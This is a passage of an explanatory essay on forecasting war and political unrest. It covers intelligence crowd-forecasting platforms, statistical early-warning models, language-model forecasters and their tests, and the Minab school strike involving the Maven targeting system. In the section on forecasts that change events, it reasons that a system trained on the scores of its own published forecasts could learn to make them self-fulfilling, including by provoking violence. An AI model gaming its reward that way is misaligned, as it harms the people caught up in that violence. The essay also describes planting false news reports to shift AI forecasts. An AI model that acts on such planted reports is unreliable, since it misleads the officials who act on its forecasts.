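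The documents give other reasons for these choices. Officials who can bet on events they influence have a conflict of interest even if no politician objects. Interviewees who wanted a classified platform worried about leaks, and Samotin and colleagues mention manipulation by hostile governments. One official told Ciocca and colleagues that "there was a fair amount of gaming going on" in the classified version, even though it used points instead of money.

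None of the interviewees whom Samotin and colleagues quote mentioned PAM or public disgust as an obstacle. Three said the Defense Department would be a poor home for a new platform. They may have been thinking of 2003, but the article doesn't explain their view. Ciocca and colleagues conclude that the neglect of forecasting had little to do with its political prominence. The interviews are a weak test of this, however, because the main question was how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which did not invite anyone to discuss a scandal. Caution about public reaction may also have shaped decisions long before the interviewees became involved. The evidence shows at most that people did not give fear of another outcry as the reason for letting the ICPM die.

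### Britain's platform and the RAND archive

IARPA tried again to improve on crowd forecasts with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, whose teams combined human judgement with computer models. The competition ended in 2020, the year the ICPM lost its funding.

Britain started its own platform that year, Cosmic Bazaar, a prediction poll for civil servants, diplomats and intelligence analysts that runs on unclassified systems. By April 2021 about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by November the total was 19,000. The platform ranks people by accuracy and gives them no material reward. Ciocca and colleagues present it as a model for the United States, but they report participation figures without an accuracy score or an example of a decision that a forecast changed. The ICPM had also attracted thousands of users but had little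 influence.

The American successor began outside government as Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Foretell became INFER, which the University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory ran with the software firm Cultivate Labs. The National Intelligence Council backed INFER, and the public version opened in February 2022. The site began with emerging technology and climate change, which may reflect Foretell's specialism in technology rather than caution about war, and it soon widened its range. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes forecasts on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as a source of information for the US government.

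In February 2024 the programme moved to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). Its intended readers included soldiers, intelligence agencies and analysts across government. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* reports that forecasters made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. Most were unpaid, but the initiative paid a group with top-ranked accuracy (RAND, *Hear from Pro Forecasters*).

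The initiative had also addressed a complaint that the ICPM produced numbers without reasons. The initiative's archive contains 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 forecasters and 183,752 written rationales, or roughly nine rationales for every ten forecasts. Over seven seasons, the initiative published 409 questions and scored 298.

All this is now a read-only record. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive page, the programme has ended and the platform has shut down, but the page gives neither a date nor a reason. The closure came after 22 May 2025, when RAND (2025) still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND remained interested in the subject, and in 2026 it published a proposal by Stebbins and colleagues for adding forecasting to intelligence analysis. Without a stated reason, the closure is not evidence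 of public repugnance, bureaucratic neglect or a shortage of money.

In 2022 Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, a range that begins in 2027. The average answer was 74 percent. One of the platforms that had made the interviewees hopeful has already become an archive.

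## How AI systems forecast conflict and how accurate they are

RAND's crowd-forecasting platform is now an archive, but in February 2026 RAND completed an AI system that forecasts political events without a crowd. UN agencies, the EU's diplomatic service and the Dutch foreign ministry already use software that predicts violence. Most such software is either a statistical early-warning model, which finds patterns in counts of past violence, or a language model, which takes a written question and recent news and returns a probability. Neither involves betting, so the argument for using them depends largely on their accuracy.

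### From event counts to predicted violence

A statistical model starts from a record of past events. ACLED, a non-profit organisation in Wisconsin, pays about 150 researchers around the world to log riots, government crackdowns, gang fights, military attacks and other violence. Its forecasting model, CAST, works roughly as follows:

1. Count the events of each type in each place and month.
2. Add other indicators, such as infant mortality and whether peace talks have taken place.
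3. Find the patterns that came before more or less violence in the past.
4. Apply those patterns to the latest data to predict events up to six months ahead.

CAST predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting, would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. All three numbers were correct, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). This is weak evidence of CAST's accuracy, because a model that covers many places every month will get some exactly right by luck.

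The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the political scientist Håvard Hegre leads at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also takes account of conditions that make violence more likely, such as the presence of oil or diamonds, which successful rebels can sell. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, and Hegre has trained NATO officials to use it.

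A single predicted number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose a model predicts an average of ten deaths next month in each of two districts. In one, a long feud kills between eight and twelve people almost every month. The other has a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of a massacre that kills 1,000. An aid agency would prepare differently for each. Hegre (2025) expects conflict models to become far more useful once they give probabilities for every possible outcome, and lists several ways to do this. In bootstrapping, researchers refit the model on many random resamples of the past data and see how much its predictions vary. Conformal prediction uses the size of the model's earlier errors to decide how wide the range of predicted outcomes should be.

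Forecasting models can use data other than event counts, such as newspaper text. The economists Mueller and Rauh reduced 3.8 million newspaper articles to a set of topics and fed these to a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree might first separate countries with recent violence from peaceful ones and then use the topics in their newspapers, so the same topic can affect the forecast differently in each group.

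The International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, uses similar methods to predict how many people will flee their homes. In its first forecast, on 1 April 2026, it predicted that drought, floods and fighting would displace 304,362 people in Somalia over the next three months. On 20 April one of its data scientists thought the figure might be only a few percent off, but more than two months of the forecast period remained.

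### Why the outbreak of a war is hard to predict and to score

Past conflict is the best predictor of future conflict, according to Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist. Records of past fighting help models forecast next month's fighting in a country already at war, but intelligence agencies most need warning about countries still at peace. Corrado Scognamillo of the UNDP's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that the unit finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once strife has begun. Scognamillo considers all models unreliable at predicting new conflicts because the data often don't capture what sets them off. Inequality that has been growing for years may matter less than a sudden change in how people see it.

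Forecasting models can be badly wrong. According to MIT Technology Review, a study by the Oslo institute put Syria's chance of violence at less than 0.05 percent. The institute published it in 2011, the year Syria's civil war began.

Mueller and Rauh are more hopeful than Scognamillo. They tested their newspaper model on "hard cases", meaning outbreaks in countries without a recent history of violence, and concluded that useful forecasts were possible even with so few examples to learn from. The two views may be compatible, because a model can identify a group of peaceful countries at unusually high risk without being able to predict which of them will go to war, or when.

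Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflect such a partial success. Suppose war breaks out in 20 of 10,000 cases, where each case is a peaceful country in a particular month. One forecaster gives every case a 0.2 percent chance of war. Another gives 100 cases a 10 percent chance and the rest 0.1 percent, and ten of the 20 wars begin among those 100. A government would much prefer the second forecaster, who placed half the wars in 1 percent of the cases. Yet the two have almost the same Brier score, 0.0020 for the first and 0.0019 for the second.

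The Brier score is also lenient towards a forecast like the one for Syria. When a war happens, a forecast of 0.05 percent scores 0.999 and a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.903, although the second probability is a hundred times higher. A logarithmic score separates them more clearly, with penalties of 7.6 (−ln(0.0005)) and 3.0 (−ln(0.05)). But a forecast of exactly zero for an event that happens brings an infinite penalty, so a single mistake can decide the whole comparison.

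### How a language model produces a probability

A language-model forecaster can take on a question that no database covers, such as whether a particular general will resign. A full system goes through these steps, though many leave some of them out:

1. The operator supplies the question, its closing date and the rules for deciding the answer.
2. A search program finds relevant news articles.
3. The model writes out its reasoning about the evidence and ends with a probability.
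4. The operator repeats this several times, or with several models, and combines the answers.
5. A formula adjusts the result to fit the system's past record.

If five runs of a system put the probability of a coup at 15, 20, 20, 30 and 40 percent, their average is 25 percent. If events that the system put at about 25 percent in the past happened only 15 percent of the time, a final correction lowers the forecast to 15 percent. The operator must calculate this correction only from questions that closed before the new forecast. Otherwise the correction uses information that nobody had when the forecast was due.

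Averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found that different models made fairly similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.62 on events from the second half of 2025 onwards. Asking a sixth similar model therefore adds much less than asking a sixth person with different information. *ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would choose a few specialised programs for each question, perhaps one on Israeli politics and another on oil markets, and compare their evidence when they disagree. The paper reports no results.

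Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used one language model to write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another to discard or repair bad ones. This left about 52,000 of some 745,000 candidate questions. Their sample question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025.

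During training, the model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. Part of its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60 percent, but only 0.27 if it states 90. A model can guarantee itself a reward of zero on every hard question by stating a probability of zero, which gives it little reason to look for the answer, so the researchers added a reward for being right. Rewarding correct answers alone made the probabilities less reliable, so they kept both parts. The finished model, though small, matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025.

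### How the outcome can leak into a test

Researchers often test a forecaster on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. This risks leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model. A language model trained on reports of a coup can give that coup a 95 percent chance without any forecasting skill. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem, according to work cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). The usual remedy is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date on which its training data end.

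*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* treats bets settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to the four Claude models it tested. But its own table of cutoffs shows that training data ran to July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so those three models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Only Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, was tested entirely on bets settled after its training data ended.

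Search can also reveal the answer, because a news site may update an article after its publication date and a search engine may rank pages by what later turned out to be important. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines and used fixed monthly snapshots of the world's news. They also left out articles from the month before a question closed. Questions themselves can contain hints, and when the researchers left these in the training data, the model became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

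### Eleven moments in the Iran war

Li and colleagues tested five language models on the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The models' training had ended before then, so it could not have included the war's events. The researchers chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by asking five people in the Middle East what they remembered most vividly. For each moment, they gave the models news articles dated before it, from a collection that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The models then estimated the probabilities of 42 developments. The researchers counted a development as having happened if it occurred before they wrote the paper in mid-March, at least a week after the forecast.

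The table gives the average of the five models' probabilities for six of the questions.

| Date | Development | Average probability | Happened by mid-March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The US strikes Iranian territory | 81% | Yes |
| 27 February | The US puts sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action | 52% | No |
| 1 March | NATO becomes involved | 22% | No |
| 2 March | Gas prices rise sharply after Qatar halts production | 88% | Yes |
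| 2 March | Iran withdraws from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments | 82% | No |
| 2 March | Someone uses nuclear weapons | 9% | No |

The models did best on questions about the war's economic effects, where the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome was 21 percentage points, compared with 33 for questions about political signals or the spread of the war. Several answers showed a good grasp of how institutions work, citing for example NATO's consensus rule and the fact that Iran had not attacked a member. The models were less reliable on what individual governments would do. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a 65 percent chance that Britain would join the war directly, partly because opposition politicians were calling for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 18 percent, citing Britain's lack of warships in the Gulf.

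On the eve of the war, some of the forecasts were hard to reconcile. GPT-5.4 put the chance of US strikes at 75 percent and the chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy first at 60 percent. Together, these figures imply at least a 35 percent chance that the United States would bomb Iran while still putting sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force. The researchers asked each question separately, so nothing ensured that the answers were consistent. PAM's market maker would have automatically kept prices on such questions consistent.

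Across all 42 questions, the average gap was 28 points. GPT-5.4 had the largest, at 37, but it also tended to give more cautious probabilities, and this measure gives better scores to exaggerated forecasts, as the plain distance did in the comparison of the ICPM with intelligence reports. The ranking of the models therefore means little. One war is also not enough to show whether the forecasts on the nuclear question, which averaged 9 percent, were accurate. They look accurate because nobody used a nuclear weapon, but the true risk might have been much lower than 9 percent.

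The study also failed to keep out all later news. When asked whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a probability of 95 percent. Its answer included reports that Iran had already fired on American bases and that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader, which happened on 3 March. This was probably because a news site had updated an article without changing its date. The test therefore avoided leakage through training but not through the news, and the 95 percent was not a forecast. The answers quoted for 27 February seem less affected by later news, since GPT-5.4's still listed the talks in Geneva as a reason to think war was avoidable.

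The researchers also used hindsight in choosing moments that had already turned out to be important. An analyst on 27 February would not have known to ask about that day in particular. A fair trial of early warning would also include many tense weeks in which nothing happened.

The models' estimates of how the war would end improved as it went on. Before the first strikes, they rated a fairly quick diplomatic settlement the most likely outcome, even though their other forecasts gave a high chance of strikes. By 6 March, most forecast a fragile pause in about four to eight weeks and no lasting settlement for months or years. A ceasefire came in April, roughly within that range.

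### Accuracy against experts and market prices

In 2024, language models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. That result is out of date, because developers have since replaced the models and learned to add search, repeated runs and special training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports in its survey of earlier work that a combination of 12 models rivalled a human crowd on 31 questions in 2024. Later systems narrowed the gap to the best human forecasters but did not close it.

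Two studies from 2026 give Brier scores. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested models on Polymarket questions without letting them search. Opus 4.1, the model with the clean test, scored 0.183, a modest improvement on the 0.216 scored by forecasting the same base rate for every question. Newer Claude models did no better, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four freely available language models with existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, crowds such as INFER's, or statistical models, and the researchers corrected them for past errors. Again, the language models could not search.

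| Study | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Same base rate for every question | 0.216 |
| | Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Best single language model | 0.095 |
| | Existing market, crowd or statistical forecast | 0.076 |
| | Existing forecast combined with the language models | 0.073 |

The scores from the two studies cannot be compared because the questions were different. A model that scores 0.095 on easy questions may be worse than one that scores 0.183 on hard ones. In the second study, the best language model scored about 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts.

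Yet adding the weaker forecasts improved the stronger ones by 3.35 percent. A weaker forecaster helps when its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the stronger one's. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 30 percent, a market's forecast is 20 percent and a model's is 45 percent. The model is further off, but a mixture with 60 percent of the weight on the market and 40 percent on the model gives exactly 30 percent. If the model's forecast had been 15 percent, both would have been too low, and averaging them would have made the market's forecast worse.

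The language models improved forecasts more where markets had little trading or crowds were small, so they may be especially useful for questions about small countries, which few people follow. The benefit halved when the models were given the existing forecast before making their own, so an agency would do better to collect the AI's estimate first and show it the crowd's afterwards, if at all.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple way to use any independence between human and machine errors in yes-or-no judgements. A person and a machine answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right 70 percent of the time, the machine is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, this method is right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for a majority vote of three people. In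 six sets of real decisions, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the method beat the majority vote by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements.

These studies do not show whether AI has caught up with expert forecasters on wars. Neither of the two that give Brier scores included experts. Neither let the models read the news, so both probably understate what a full system can do, and stronger models have appeared since. The evidence on conflict is especially thin. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* had only 34 geopolitical questions from the later period, on which Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. About five questions on which one model was confidently right and the other confidently wrong would be enough to produce that difference.

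### Wagers among AI models

A combined forecast needs a rule for how much weight each model gets. A prediction market weights people's forecasts through money, since those who are confident buy more. Researchers have adapted the idea to AI models, using wagers that involve no real money. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme.

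Each model reports a probability and a wager w. When the outcome is known, the program calculates

payout = w × (S − B − c × w)

where S is the model's score, B is a benchmark based on how well the other models did, and c is a constant that the operator chooses. S can be 1 minus the model's Brier score on the question, so that higher is better. Since a model's own probability affects only S, it does best by reporting its true estimate.

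A model's best wager is proportional to its expected advantage over the others. With c at 0.1, a model with an expected advantage of 0.05 should wager 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25. If it wagered 0.5, its expected payout would be zero. A model with no advantage should wager nothing. The forecasts are then averaged, weighted by wager. If one model wagers 0.25 on a 30 percent chance of a coup and another wagers 0.05 on a 10 percent chance, the combined forecast is about 27 percent.

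If the benchmark B is the average of the other models' scores, a model can sometimes profit whatever happens. Suppose two models with equal wagers forecast 20 and 80 percent. Their scores average 0.66 whether or not the event happens, while a third model that forecasts 50 percent scores 0.75 either way, so it could collect a payout without knowing anything. Averaging the two forecasts first, to 50 percent, and scoring that average raises the benchmark to 0.75 and removes the guaranteed profit. With either benchmark, the operator may pay out more than it takes in, but its possible loss has a fixed limit however many models take part, as a market maker's does.

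The experiments used the payouts only as a training signal. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained a small additional program for each to decide how much to wager based on the model's internal state. The method performed about as well as systems with central access to every model. But the tests used medical and general-knowledge questions and artificial forecasting problems, not real political events. Outbreaks of war would be harder, because a model needs many questions with known outcomes to learn where it has an advantage.

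### Systems built for governments

Government systems depend heavily on data that others do not have. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think-tank, urged the United States and Britain to build a joint warning system. It argued that fixing the intelligence agencies' data problems, rather than doing more AI research, would overcome many of the technical obstacles.

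The German defence ministry will get a "prediction hub" from the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich. The project is adding images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras, which may reveal changes in traffic or in how protesters gather, hold their ground and disperse. Other suppliers collect information from people, partly because disinformation has made social media a less reliable measure of public anger. Aldebaran Threat Consultants, in Dubai, compiles databases from a network of human sources, and some of its defence-ministry clients plan to use the databases in their own models. The Economist gives no accuracy figures for these systems.

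RAND uses the name Integrated Strategic Forecasting for both a human forecasting method and an AI system. In the human method, which RAND published with the forecasting site Metaculus, experts imagine several possible futures and identify early signs of each, and a crowd then forecasts those signs. RAND completed the AI system in February 2026. The two are probably related, since RAND lists Anthony Vassalo, who described the AI system to The Economist, as a director of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which produced the human method. But the magazine does not explain how the AI system works or whether it follows the same steps.

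In May 2026 The Economist asked RAND whether a popular uprising was likely in Iran. The published forecast came from an AI system, which put the chance of regime collapse or replacement by the end of the year at 20 percent. The magazine said that many experts would give a lower figure. The forecast also covers regime change without an uprising, such as a military coup. The system had no classified information, and nobody at RAND checked its inputs or its answer, which staff would normally do for a government client.

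The Iranian forecast cannot show whether the system is, as Vassalo calls it, "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted. If the regime survives the year, the 20 percent forecast will score 0.04, and an expert who said 5 percent will get a better score of 0.0025. That would prove little, because a regime with a 20 percent chance of falling survives four times in five.

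## Which objections remain when an AI makes the forecast

RAND put the chance of regime collapse or replacement in Iran at 20 percent without anyone placing a bet, so strangers can't profit if the regime falls violently and a militia commander can't collect a payout by helping it fall. The objections about profiting from death and rewarding violence don't apply to a forecast made by software alone. Manipulation and leaks are still possible in other forms, and some objections concern the forecast itself.

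### How betting can return

RAND's system may still use people's judgments, since Fortune (2026) reports that it draws partly on the pooled opinions of people who are not subject-matter experts. The objection to profit does not apply to this, because giving an opinion is not placing a bet.

Some objections to betting on war remain if the AI uses market prices. The most accurate forecasts in Tiwari and colleagues' tests combined language models with existing forecasts, some of which were market prices. An agency that used Polymarket prices in this way would depend on bets about war without placing any. The betting would go on without the agency, so its share of the blame is small, but its use of the prices would give the exchange a new argument for offering war contracts. Manipulation of the market would also distort the agency's forecast. If the market price has 60 percent of the weight and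 someone pushes it up by 10 points, the forecast rises by 6. A poll of unpaid forecasters would avoid most of these problems, and in the Good Judgment Project's experiments such polls did about as well as play-money markets.

People can also trade on an AI's published forecasts. Suppose someone buys 10,000 contracts on an uprising at 5 cents each. If a respected AI raises its forecast and the market price follows to 12 cents, the holder can sell for a $700 profit, which is a reason to plant false news for the AI to read. An employee who sees a forecast before it is published could also buy before everyone else. Hegseth's directive would forbid Pentagon staff to do this, but a think-tank would need its own rule.

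### Planted stories and revealing questions

In a market, a manipulator risks money to distort the price, and a better-informed trader may profit from correcting it. Neither protection exists when an AI forecasts from news reports. Suppose a system starts with a 5 percent chance of a coup, and each report of unusual troop movements raises the odds by half. A hostile government plants the same false report on five websites. If the system counts the five reports as separate evidence, its forecast rises to 29 percent. If it treats them as one report, the forecast rises only to 7 percent.

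In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, calls deliberately false information an especially serious obstacle to prediction. He thinks AI is making it worse by mass-producing disinformation and fake images. He does not describe a case in which someone changed a conflict forecast this way, so the danger is plausible but undocumented. Operators can test for it by rerunning the forecast with each source left out in turn and checking whether the result depends on just one.

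They can also use sources that are harder to flood with false data. The Soufan Centre, a non-profit in New York, tries to get undercover access to group chats run by organisations that advocate political violence, according to The Economist. People there express feelings they rarely show in public. But using these chats raises a privacy problem, since their members have not agreed to supply data to a forecasting model.

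An AI forecaster can also leak secrets through the questions people ask it. If an officer planning a raid asks a commercial model whether a certain president will still be in power next month, the company that runs the model may keep a record. Anyone who obtains that record learns what interests the officer, even if the answer is worthless. Running the model on a classified network keeps the questions out of the company's records. If the agency must use a model outside that network, it can ask the same questions about fifty countries every month so that no single question stands out.

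Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* favours closer ties between agencies and AI companies, and says the companies may benefit most from access to government data, which they could use to train their models. A model might reveal its training data to another customer, so an agency would have to keep any model trained on secrets separate from those other customers use.

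Published AI forecasts can also reveal intelligence sources. If an agency's published probability of a coup jumps overnight after the agency adds intercepted messages to its data, the plotters can infer that someone is reading their messages. A sharp price move in a classified market can reveal a new source in the same way.

### What a published forecast can do to people

Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance, whether or not the predictions are justified. Suppose a model lists 100 districts, each with a 10 percent chance of unrest. An aid agency would find the list useful, but a government that arrested activists in all 100 districts would, on average, make arrests in 90 where there would otherwise have been no unrest, and might provoke it in some of them.

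Forecasts may also draw unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people. If an armed group knows which district families will flee to, it can put roadblocks on the way or look for recruits when they arrive. The International Organisation for Migration (IOM) published its April 2026 forecast of displacement in Somalia with reduced geographic detail. The Economist presents this as a response to such dangers, though it does not quote IOM's reasons. IOM's earlier *Somalia Movement Projections Dashboard* estimated movements within and between individual districts, which gives this explanation some support.

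Leaving out detail makes a forecast less useful for some decisions. IOM's *Drought displaces nearly 62,000 in Somalia as climate shocks intensify* (2026) projected that drought would displace nearly 125,000 more people from April to June, even with normal or better rains. A total like that helps a donor decide how much to give, but a charity can't use it to decide where to drill a well.

Someone who understood the software perfectly could still object to publishing the district figures. The same objection applies to a human analyst's forecast, but software can produce a new estimate for every district every month at little cost, so there is much more to publish. An AI forecast is easier to keep private than a market price, because traders must see the price to trade, whereas an operator can show an AI's output to only a few aid agencies.

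### When a forecast changes the event

Brenner points out that governments react to one another's moves, unlike rain, which does not stop because someone carries an umbrella. A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the event, and self-fulfilling if it leads them to bring it about.

Suppose that two ethnic groups in one country will arm themselves if a public forecast puts the chance of violence above 30 percent, and that another country's government will reinforce the palace guard if one puts the chance of a coup above 30 percent.

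| Event | True chance if the published forecast is 30% or lower | True chance if it is higher | Published forecasts that would be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic violence | 10% | 95% | 10% and 95% |
| Coup | 80% | 5% | None |

In the first country, the forecaster can publish 10 percent or 95 percent and be right either way, but publishing 95 percent will probably cause the violence. The 95 percent forecast also gets a better (lower) average Brier score, 0.0475 against 0.09, because near-certain events are easier to score well on. A system trained to improve the scores of its own published forecasts could therefore learn to cause violence, even with no money involved. Chandak and colleagues avoided this problem by training on past news, whose outcomes the model could not affect. The problem would arise if developers trained a system on events that its earlier forecasts had influenced.

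In the second country, no published number can be right, and a useful warning looks like a mistake. If the system puts the chance of a coup at 80 percent and the guard prevents it, the forecast scores 0.64, which is worse than the 0.0025 that a forecast of 5 percent would have scored if no coup followed. But the lower forecast would have left the palace exposed. An agency that kept only the systems with the best scores would tend to discard those that gave useful warnings.

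Forecasting that an attack is unlikely can also make it more likely. Brenner cites Handel's paradox, which holds that the riskier a move looks, the less the other side expects it, and so the safer it becomes. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. If a government published its AI forecasts, an enemy could look for the attacks with the lowest probabilities.

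The agency can get around the scoring problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the chance of a coup if the guard stays as it is and the chance if it doubles. It can then score the forecast for the response the government chose. Anthony Vassalo told Fortune that RAND's results are meant to show policymakers how sanctions, diplomacy or support for civil society would shift the probabilities. But past data may not show what a response would cause, a problem PAM's "what if" bets also had.

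### Forecasts about named people

A forecast that a country has a 15 percent chance of a coup may lead to an evacuation plan, but a forecast that a particular general has a 15 percent chance of leading one may lead to his arrest. If his government acted on 100 forecasts like that, it would arrest about 85 people who were not going to lead a coup. The general probably could not see the forecast or correct an error in the data behind it. People's modest unease about an algorithm that predicts patients' life expectancy suggests that they may dislike personal predictions even in a hospital.

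Agencies could also use such forecasts to detect insider threats, employees who might betray secrets, which Just Security lists among the possible uses of AI. Suppose an agency has 100,000 employees, ten of them spies, and its software flags 90 percent of the spies and 1 percent of everybody else. It will flag nine spies and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will be guilty. The list may still be worth having if the next step is a discreet check of computer records, but not if it is dismissal.

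There is no sharp line between forecasts about a country and forecasts about its leaders, since whether a president will lose power is a question about both. A forecast's possible consequences are a better guide to whether it is objectionable than whether it names someone. A forecast that a private citizen will become violent can change how the police treat that person for years, while a forecast that a president will lose an election has little effect on the president beyond that of existing opinion polls.

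### Who answers for the number

A superior can ask an analyst why they misjudged a coup, but when software makes the mistake, the developer, the analyst who wrote the question and the official who acted on the answer can each blame the others. The outcome alone doesn't show whether anyone was at fault, because a sound forecast can still be wrong. Responsibility has to depend on what people did, including whether anyone checked the inputs and who decided that a 70 percent probability was enough to act on.

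Just Security argues that agencies must be able to explain their conclusions and must understand a system's training data, biases and typical failures, although companies want to keep many of these details secret. A complete explanation is probably too much to require, since nobody can fully explain a market price or an experienced analyst's hunch either. But an agency can still ask what evidence the system used and how accurate it has been on similar questions.

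Human checks, like those that RAND's staff make for government clients, mean little if the person doing them has no time to disagree.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images described by Air Force Times.

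People suspected AI within days. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, and named the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and can suggest targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

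Early reporting suggested that the software was not to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officers and people familiar with the campaign, who thought that the site had probably come from a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the new wall and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

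Later reports complicated this account. In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software that old intelligence needed rechecking (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). In October Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended the site for attack, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

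These accounts are compatible because Maven could have based a recommendation on an outdated human record. Albergotti's conclusion that the early suspicion of AI was wrong now looks too strong.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | The UN mission, and a preliminary US military finding reported in March | Established |
| The information about the site was out of date | Several news organisations' sources, and satellite images that show the change | Well supported |
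| Maven recommended the site, and staff trusted it too much | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Reported, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it |
| A human made the final decision | Bloomberg's description of the process, and the opinion of the retired general David Petraeus | Likely |
| Officers would have struck the school without Maven | None | Unknown |
| A language model contributed to the mistake | None | Unknown |

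The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November.

Human Rights Watch (2026) held the military responsible without needing to know how the software worked. Its Washington director said the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions. On this view, relying on a machine leaves a commander as responsible as relying on an old map would.

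Targeting software helps people decide what stands at a place and whether to strike it, while a forecaster estimates how likely something is to happen by a certain date. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed on an old label rather than a bad probability, so the strike is some evidence about how people treat a machine's output under pressure, but not about the accuracy of conflict forecasts. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left people with more recommendations to check. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points to the gap between what such systems can do and the rules for how people use them.

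The distinction between forecasting and targeting disappears when a forecast selects a target. If software estimates an 80 percent chance that a missile will be launched from a certain building by morning, and an officer bombs the building, anyone who objects to AI targeting has the same reason to object to the forecast. A targeting scandal could also hurt a forecaster that has no part in targeting. Albergotti notes that a single fatal accident led Uber to close its whole self-driving programme, and the forecasting project of 2003 ran into trouble because it shared an office with an unpopular surveillance project.

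### What surveys reveal about objections to AI

Some objections to AI fade as it gets better, while others do not. *Performance or Principle*, a working paper by the Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley, reports a survey designed to separate the two. Alvin Roth reproduced its abstract in his blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 American adults gave ten ratings each, covering 940 occupations.

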